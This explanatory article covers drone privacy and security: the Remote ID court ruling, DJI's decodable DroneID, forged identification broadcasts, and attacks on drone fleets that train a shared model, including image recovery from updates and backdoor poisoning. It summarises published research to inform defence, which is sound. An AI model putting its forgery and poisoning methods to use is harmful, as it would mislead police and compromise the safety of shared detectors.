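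Judge Pillard reasoned that drones fly in the open, so pilots generally can't expect a drone system's location to stay private during a flight. Public movements can still be protected if the government records enough of them. In two earlier cases, the Supreme Court objected to tracking a car for 28 days and to collecting 127 days of phone location data. The court gave three reasons why Remote ID was different.

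First, the rule requires drones to carry a transmitter but does not direct the police to monitor it. Second, the tracking is brief and local. The average recreational pilot flew seven times a month, for about 94 minutes in total, and Brennan himself estimated the signal's range at about a mile. Third, the message contains no name. The rule let only the FAA match a serial number to the owner's registration, and only for aviation safety and security.

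Brennan asked the court to strike down the whole rule, so he had to show that it would be unlawful in every application. A pilot whom the police had tracked for months, or located inside a home, could still bring a case. The 94-minute average also comes from hobbyists. Someone who inspects roofs for a living may fly every day, and their broadcasts would reveal their working hours and their customers' addresses.

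### What has changed since the ruling

The limit on matching serial numbers to names has weakened. By July 2024, the FAA was telling its staff that law enforcement agencies could also match broadcasts to registrations. In *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty*, President Trump (2025) ordered the FAA to provide, within 60 days, automated, real-time access to the personal data associated with the signals to federal, state and local agencies. The order covers enforcement of any applicable federal or state law, which is much broader than aviation safety. It also requires privacy safeguards and compliance with the Privacy Act.

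Police also have clearer permission to receive drones' public identification broadcasts. *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (IANS, 2026) reports a legal opinion of 24 November 2026, which concludes that receiving them generally does not violate the federal Wiretap Act. State eavesdropping laws may still apply. In *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026), Charles Werner of the non-profit DroneResponders says detection will show police more clearly how many drones are flying and how they behave, and argues that local forces have lacked the data they need to justify more funding. This is a reasonable use of the data, but it gives police a reason to keep records of flights, and the court had seen no sign of extended surveillance.

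The short range offers little protection against an organisation with many receivers. If each has a range of one mile (1.6 kilometres), about 120 in a regular grid could cover a city of 800 square kilometres. Buildings would block some signals, so a real network would need more, but the receivers can be ordinary phones or similar devices.

The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet to private companies, which would store the data for the agency, but its *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) dropped that requirement. Europe kept it for some areas. *Remote identification* (Di Rubbo, 2020), a presentation for the EU's aviation safety agency, lists network identification as a requirement in zones with U-space, the European system for managing drone traffic. Sharifi and colleagues expect US traffic management to collect Remote ID data on cloud platforms as well.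 A central record would help to prevent collisions, but it would also let anyone with access to it track drones without a grid of receivers.

### DJI's own tracking signal

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, had already built a separate signal called DroneID into its products. It was meant to give authorised users such as the police the positions of the drone and its operator. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (2023), Nico Schiller and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre tested whether anyone else could read the signal.

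The team reverse-engineered DJI's firmware to learn how the drone builds the message. They then recorded the signal with inexpensive, off-the-shelf radio equipment and wrote a decoder for it. The data were not encrypted, so anyone with similar equipment and software could read the operator's position. The unusual format had kept casual listeners from reading the data, but it no longer does so once somebody publishes a decoder.

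The team also found 16 security flaws in DJI's products, some of which let them gain elevated privileges on two drones. These flaws matter to the police as well as to pilots, because someone who controls a drone's software may be able to disable or bypass its safeguards.

Encrypting DroneID would not have defeated its purpose, since only authorised receivers were supposed to read it. Remote ID, however, is designed to be public. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2023), the European technical standard, includes no measures to protect the confidentiality or integrity of the data, on the grounds that the law requires an open and documented protocol.

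### Forged broadcasts

Because the messages have no integrity protection, a receiver can't tell whether they are genuine. CEN states that the standard can't ensure that a message comes from a registered operator's drone, or detect a false registration number. An attacker could program a small transmitter to send correctly formatted messages about a drone that does not exist. A few such messages near an airport might be enough to interrupt flights. An attacker could also copy the serial number that a neighbour's drone broadcasts and make it appear that the drone had flown over a prison.

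EU law requires manufacturers to make the identification system harder to tamper with, and the drone checks that the operator has entered a valid registration number. Neither measure stops an attacker from broadcasting false data with a home-made transmitter. A criminal can also fly a home-made drone that broadcasts nothing. Honest pilots therefore reveal their exact positions, but the police can't be sure that a broadcast is true, or that no drone is nearby when they receive no broadcast.

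Police can check the drone's reported position with other sensors. If radar or a camera shows nothing at that position, the drone probably isn't there. This doesn't work for the pilot's position, because a person standing in a field looks the same whether or not they are flying a drone. Police could look for the controller's radio signal, but they would need direction-finding equipment, not just a phone.

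The standard allows manufacturers to add a digital signature, which would let receivers detect forged messages. As with signed satellite data, an attacker could still replay a genuine message, so receivers should reject any message whose timestamp is more than a few seconds old. A signature also wouldn't guarantee that the position is correct, because the drone would still sign a wrong position caused by false satellite signals or by its owner tampering with its sensors.

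### Pseudonyms and blurred positions

A drone could hide its identity from the public and still reveal it to an authority. The US rule allows this in principle, because a drone with a built-in transmitter may broadcast a temporary session ID instead of its serial number. As of July 2024, however, the FAA had not established a policy for using session IDs.

Tedeschi, Sciancalepore and Di Pietro designed a more complete scheme in *ARID* (2021). It uses short-lived pseudonyms that only a trusted authority can link to the drone and its operator. In outline, such a scheme can work in four steps:

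1. The authority publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key secret.
2. For each message, the drone encrypts its permanent identity together with a fresh random number, so the result looks different every time.
3. The drone broadcasts this result in place of its serial number, along with the usual positions and a code that shows the message is authentic.
4. If somebody reports a dangerous flight, the authority decrypts the pseudonym and finds the operator.

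With identity $\text{id}$, random number $r$ and the authority's public key $k$, the pseudonym is

$$c = \text{Enc}_k(\text{id}, r)$$

On a 3DR Solo drone, the most demanding version of ARID took about 11.23 milliseconds and used about 4.72 millijoules to generate a message. At one message a second, a 20-minute flight would use about 5.7 joules, or less than 0.01% of a 20-watt-hour battery. The time and energy needed for computation are therefore not good reasons to reject such schemes. Deciding who may ask the authority for a name is harder, especially if every local police force has automatic access.

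A drone that broadcasts under a pseudonym still reveals its positions. An observer can link the messages from one flight by following the drone's path, and can easily recognise a pilot across flights if the pilot always takes off from the same garden.

Blurring the pilot's position would help with this. The drone could broadcast a point a few hundred metres from the pilot and include the exact position in encrypted form for the authority. The drone's own position should stay exact, because other aircraft need it to avoid collisions.

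The method of blurring matters. If the drone added a new random error to every message, an observer could remove most of it by averaging. The error of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error of one message and $n$ is the number of messages. With an error of 300 metres and 1,200 messages, the average would be within about 9 metres of the pilot. The drone should therefore use the same error throughout a flight, and reuse it whenever the pilot returns to the same place.

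Blurring the pilot's position would make it harder for other people to find the pilot. A stalking victim, for example, could no longer walk towards the pilot or photograph them, and would have to wait for the police to decrypt the exact position. Blurring would also require a change to the US rule, which limits the error in the controller's reported altitude.

### Recognising a drone by its radio

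The drone copies its position into a message and broadcasts it without using a trained model, so the pilot would lose just as much privacy with a drone that had none. Trained models could add to this loss by recognising drones that don't broadcast a fixed identity.

They can do this because no two radios are exactly alike. For example, if the crystals that set the frequency of two transmitters differ by 10 parts per million, their signals at 2.4 GHz differ by 24 kilohertz. In a method called radio fingerprinting, a neural network can learn combinations of many such small differences.

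In *RF Fingerprinting Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Non-standard Transmitter Waveforms* (2020), Soltani, Reus-Muns and colleagues tested radio fingerprinting on seven drones of the same model, hovering in a chamber that absorbs radio reflections. A hovering drone's small movements change its signal, which can confuse a neural network trained on earlier recordings. By combining several networks, the team identified the right drone 95% of the time under signal conditions absent from the training data, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

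Other studies report high accuracy on the easier task of identifying a device's type. In *Detection and Classification of UAVs Using RF Fingerprints in the Presence of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth Interference* (2020), Ezuma, Erden and colleagues distinguished 15 types of drone controller with 98.13% accuracy when the signal was strong. This would help police tell what kind of drone is nearby, but not whose it is, because many people own the same kind.

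Identifying one drone among all those in a city would be much harder than identifying one among seven. If a network wrongly matched a new drone to each stored fingerprint 1% of the time, a database of 1,000 drones would produce about ten false matches for every flight. Weak signals and interference would probably make identification even harder.

A trained model may also recognise the person flying. In *Drone Pilot Identification by Classifying Radio-Control Signals*, Shoufan, Al-Angari and colleagues (2018) told 20 trained pilots apart with about 90% accuracy, using the commands they sent to a drone. An outsider would usually not have those commands. Remote ID gives only one position a second, which shows much less about how someone moves the sticks, and a drone on an automatic route reveals little about its pilot's habits.

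For now, an observer rarely needs these methods, because the serial number already links one flight to the next. They would matter more if regulators introduced pseudonyms, since a pseudonym changes the message but not the radio that sends it. They could also help police detect forgeries. If ten drones with different serial numbers seem to have the same radio, the signals probably come from one transmitter on the ground.

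## Fleets that train a shared model

Suppose ten drones inspect bridges and power lines, and each photographs different damage. One has hundreds of pictures of rusty bolts but only two of cracked insulators. A detector trained on all ten collections would probably be better than ten separate ones, but one company would then hold pictures of every customer's site, as iRobot held pictures of its testers' homes. Federated learning avoids this by having each drone train the model on its own pictures and send a server only the resulting change, called an update. The server combines the ten updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the drones.

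This arrangement has to withstand two attackers. One runs the server, can read every update, and wants to learn what the drones photographed. The other controls one or two of the drones, perhaps through an ordinary security flaw like those in Unitree's robots, and wants to make the shared model fail on all ten.

### One round of training

The usual way to combine the updates is federated averaging:

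$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the model's weights at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from drone $k$, $n_k$ is the number of pictures it trained on, and $n$ is the total for the fleet. If every drone has the same number of pictures, the updates are simply averaged. The server usually has no way to check the $n_k$ that a drone reports. If nine drones report 1,000 pictures each and the tenth reports 9,000, the tenth has as much influence as the other nine together, even if its pictures don't exist.

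*Federated Learning for Object Detection* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of federated learning using drone pictures of military targets. The team divided the training pictures unevenly among four participants. The best detector reached a mean average precision of 46.7 out of 100 when each participant trained alone, 71.4 with federated learning and 73.2 with all the pictures in one place. The team works for Sherpa.ai, whose software ran the training. Rented cloud computers stood in for the drones, and the experiment included no malicious participants.

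In a test of slow connections, each participant had to send about 16 MB and receive the same amount every round, at 600 kilobits a second. That takes about 3.6 minutes each way, or 71 minutes over ten rounds, which is most of the 80 minutes that the slow link added to training. A drone would upload 160 MB in total, as much as 40 photographs of 4 MB each, so whether training a shared model saves radio time depends on how many pictures the drone would otherwise send.

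Someone also has to label the pictures. The experiment used a public collection that already had labels. If an inspection drone's pictures never leave the drone, the contractors who normally label such pictures can't see them, so the operator's own staff would have to mark the cracks and bolts on site.

### Recovering a picture from an update

An update can reveal the data behind it. Take one neuron in a linear layer, which computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from an input $x$. If $L$ is the model's error and $c$ is the rate at which it changes with $z$, the gradients for the weights and the bias are

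$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back the input $x$. If the weight gradient is (1, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5, the input was (2, 3). After one step of basic gradient descent, the update is these gradients multiplied by the same constant, which cancels in the division.

Drones train on batches of pictures and sum the gradients within each batch. Suppose a second example, (4, 1), contributes a weight gradient of (1, 0.25) and a bias gradient of 0.25. The server receives the sums, (2, 1.75) and 0.75, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives about (2.67, 2.33), which is neither input.

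However, many networks use neurons that output zero whenever $z$ is negative, and an example that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to its gradient. The gradient of a neuron that responds to only one picture in the batch therefore still reveals that picture exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, used each recovered picture to help recover others. The server uses its own copy of the model to compute what the recovered picture contributed to every other neuron's gradient, and subtracts it. In the example, subtracting the contribution of (2, 3) leaves (1, 0.25) and 0.25, and dividing the first by the second gives (4, 1).

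A server that only observed a normal training step recovered 99.7% of the pictures in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and 94.7% in batches of 128. The share fell to 17.5% in batches of 256, because too few neurons responded to only one picture. A server that tampered with the model's biases beforehand recovered more than 90% of the pictures in batches of several hundred on many of the data sets. Unusual pictures were recovered first. If that also holds for drones, the pictures a customer most wants to keep private may be the easiest to recover.

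These results don't carry over directly to the ten drones. The attack works on updates from a single training step, in networks whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives the whole input. Drone detectors normally begin with convolutional layers, which scan small patches of the picture, and each participant in the Sherpa.ai experiment went through its pictures ten times before sending anything.

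For deeper networks, an attacker can start from a random image and keep adjusting it until the gradient it would produce matches the real one. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on three object detectors, including YOLOv8-nano, which is small enough for a drone. Although the attacker knew the labels and had to recover only one picture at a time, the attack produced only noise or faint patches of colour when the detectors were trained in the normal way. It recovered a faint outline from YOLOv8-nano only when the team stopped the model's normalisation layers from rescaling values according to the current picture, which nobody does when training that model in practice.

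That is reassuring for image detectors, but the tests did not cover servers that alter the model or attackers who have a generative model of the likely images. A drone can reduce the risk from such servers by refusing any model whose structure differs from the agreed one. Small models for other sensors may be easier targets because they often begin with a fully connected layer.

### One hostile drone in ten

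The second attacker sends a false update. Suppose nine honest drones want to raise a certain weight by 1 and the tenth sends −20. The average is

$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 20}{10} = -1.1$$

so one drone has reversed the decision of the other nine. It could send −2,000 just as easily. The median of the ten values is still 1. A server can take the median separately for each weight in the model, and this tolerates large false values as long as fewer than half the drones are hostile. Krum, another robust rule, picks the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

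An attacker who wants to stay hidden will send less extreme updates. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten drones that train a shared detector of false satellite signals. Two were hostile and planted a backdoor. In 40% of their examples of false signals, they set one reading, such as signal strength, to a value at the high end of normal and labelled the example genuine. They also multiplied their updates by three. Anyone who later sent a false signal with that reading would have a better chance of fooling the whole fleet.

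| How the server combined updates | False signals with the trigger accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attackers | 63.7% | 71.1% |
| Average | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| Average weighted by reported accuracy | 94.0% | 69.0% |
| Median | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| Test of each model, then median | 61.0% | 71.4% |

Overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points under attack, so an operator watching only that figure could easily miss the backdoor. In the third row, the server gave more weight to drones that reported higher accuracy, and the attackers claimed 99%. If the honest drones reported about 71%, the false claim raised each attacker's weight from 10% to only about 13%.

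The detector was poor to begin with. About 60% of the signals were genuine, so a program that accepted everything would score about 60%. The data for all ten drones also came from recordings of a single receiver, which makes the drones more alike than those in a real fleet.

Multi-Krum did well because the team had configured it for two attackers. With four attackers, the backdoor was almost as effective as under plain averaging. Jedrzejczak and colleagues designed the method in the last row to work without a setting for how many attackers to expect. The server takes its own examples of false signals, changes one reading at a time to look normal, and checks which submitted models accept the altered examples as normal unusually often. This caught every hostile submission when the drones had similar data. When the drones had seen different proportions of false signals, it caught 8% or none,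 depending on how much the proportions differed, and the median provided most of the remaining protection.

Real fleets will usually have such differences, and the median handles them badly in another way. Suppose three drones have photographed cracked insulators and their updates raise a weight by 1, while the updates from the other seven leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.3, but the median is 0. The median discards what the three drones learned, even though the fleet trains together to share such learning.

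Poisoning can also have physical effects. In *Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025), hostile nodes sent poisoned updates and reported false positions. Collision rates stayed at or below 6% for a system with robust aggregation but exceeded 40% with plain averaging. The system with robust aggregation also had a different structure that limited the spread of local attacks, so aggregation may explain only part of the gap.

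Drones without a reliable link to a server can train a shared model by exchanging updates directly, but a hostile drone can then send different updates to different neighbours. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel et al., 2026) describes a method in which the nodes agree on a common set of updates before combining them. This requires $N \ge 3F + 1$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $F$ the number of hostile ones, so ten drones can tolerate three hostile ones. Any two groups of seven among the ten share at least four drones, so at least one shared drone is honest and would expose conflicting versions. The team tested networks of 4 to 13 nodes with standard image classifiers and did not consider privacy attacks.

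### Hiding the updates hides the attacker

The standard protection against a server that tries to inspect individual drones' updates is secure aggregation, which shows the server only their sum. One way to do this is for each pair of drones to agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so that the numbers cancel in the sum. Suppose three drones have updates of 1, 1 and −20, and the third drone is hostile. The first and second share the number 50, the second and third share 70, and the third and first share 90. If the first drone named in each pair adds the number and the other subtracts it, the server receives −39, 21 and 0. It can add these to get the correct total of −18, but it can't tell that the third drone's update was −20.

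| Drone | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +50 − 90 | −39 |
| Second | 1 | −50 + 70 | 21 |
| Third, hostile | −20 | −70 + 90 | 0 |
| Sum | −18 | 0 | −18 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum of −18 and can compute the average. But it can't identify which drone sent −20, and the median of the three masked numbers is meaningless. Multi-Krum and the test of each submitted model also fail because they require separate updates. *CQSA* (2026) describes this as blinding the server to individual updates.

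In principle, the drones and the server could compute a median on encrypted values. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why this takes a lot of computation. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but the stopping point would reveal something about the numbers. A private comparison therefore has to check every digit every time, and a median requires many comparisons for each of the model's weights.

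### Noise protects pictures and manipulations alike

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect what the server sees. Before sending its update, the drone shortens any picture's gradient that exceeds a maximum length and adds random noise. Adding or removing one example can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The factor is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 20 at $\varepsilon = 3$.

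The noise lowers accuracy, most of all for rare classes. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) split network traffic among ten simulated clients, up to four of them hostile, and combined their updates with the median. With no hostile clients, the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, fell from 0.95 without noise to 0.74 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Reaching 0.74 required adjusting the learning rate to the noise; before that, the score was 0.007. At this noise level, the detector found only about half of one rare kind of attack.

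Noise can also hide an attacker's updates. If honest updates lie between 0.9 and 1.1, a hostile update of 0.5 stands out. Once every drone adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, most honest values fall between −1 and 3, and 0.5 looks ordinary. Over many rounds, small pushes in one direction add up while the noise largely averages out. A hostile drone can also skip shortening its update and adding noise, because it does both steps itself.

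Tory and colleagues suggest that noise also makes honest updates about rare classes look more like hostile ones, so robust rules suppress both. The idea is reasonable, but their main results don't isolate this effect, because they used the median throughout and the fall in accuracy may come from the noise alone.

### Proofs, groups and trusted chips

Researchers have tried several ways to limit attackers while keeping updates private. One uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a drone prove to the server that its update obeys a rule without revealing the update. If the rule limits every value to between −2 and 2, the hostile drone in the earlier example can send nothing lower than −2, and the average is 0.7 instead of −1.1. The proof only shows that the update is within the limits, so an attacker can still plant a backdoor by sending small malicious updates over many rounds.

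Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, reduced the cost of this approach. Their system takes three rounds of messages, while the best comparable one needs 9 to 13 with 1,000 clients. But it suits a large network of phones better than ten drones. Some clients form a committee that helps decrypt the sum, and the published settings require more than

$$\frac{256 - 1}{1 - 0.05 - 3 \times 0.05} \approx 319$$

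members if 5% of the committee drop out and another 5% are hostile. In a fleet of ten, even one hostile drone is already 10%. EIFFeL, an older system, needs no such committee, but the traffic for each client grows with the square of the fleet's size.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. Ma and colleagues tested updates of up to about 16,000 numbers on a laptop-class processor. The spoofing detector, with 3,329 weights, is well within that range. A 16 MB update for a picture detector contains about 4 million numbers if each takes 4 bytes. Armadillo encrypts each number as a 253-bit number, so the update would grow to about 127 MB. At 600 kilobits a second, uploading it would take 28 minutes per round instead of 3.6, not counting the proofs.

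A less demanding option is to aggregate in groups. The server learns each group's sum and compares the groups. If the ten drones form five pairs, four pairs average 1 and the pair with the hostile drone averages −9.5, so the median across pairs is 1. However, each update is combined with only one other, so a drone that colludes with the server can subtract its own update from the pair's sum and read its partner's.

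Larger groups hide more about each drone but are more likely to include an attacker. If a fleet of ten has two hostile drones and is split at random into two groups of five, the chance that both groups contain an attacker is 5/9, or about 56%. The server then has no clean group to compare with. If the fleet is split into pairs instead, at least three of the five are always clean. FedGT, described in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), borrows from group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) describes a design that uses grouping for another reason, dividing a fleet into clusters so that a compromised drone affects mainly its own cluster.

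Trusted hardware avoids most of the mathematics. The drones encrypt their updates for a protected area of the server's processor, such as Intel's SGX, which decrypts them, computes the median and releases only the result. This is the easiest approach for a small aircraft because ordinary encryption adds very little to a 16 MB message. But the drones' owners have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program inside the protected area.

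Lesaignoux and colleagues have the server publish a proof that it removed outliers according to the agreed rule, so it can't secretly favour one participant. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under several poisoning attacks, and the proofs took minutes. The server still sees every update. The researchers deliberately left this unsolved because tackling privacy, poisoning and server dishonesty together was too much for one paper.

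### What ten drones could use now

Small drones have little computing power, memory, battery capacity or bandwidth to spare, as Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems*. An inspection drone can avoid much of this problem by training while it charges at its base and sending its updates over a wired connection, but a group of drones that has to learn during a disaster response cannot.

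Neither the picture-detector study nor the spoofing study trained a model across a real fleet. In the closest case, cited by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, Lu and Sun (2024) took a detector trained by federated learning and ran it on a real drone at a practical speed. This shows that a drone can use such a model, but not that ten drones could train one together despite dropped connections, different cameras and an attacker among them.

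For now, the choice depends largely on who owns the drones. If one company owns all ten and the server, it gains little by hiding the updates from the server, since it could download the pictures anyway. It can inspect every update and use a robust rule, and the main remaining privacy risk is that someone breaks into the server and reads the updates. If ten competing firms own the drones, each has reason to hide its updates from the server and to distrust the other nine. Trusted hardware is probably their most practical choice, provided they can agree on whose chip to trust.
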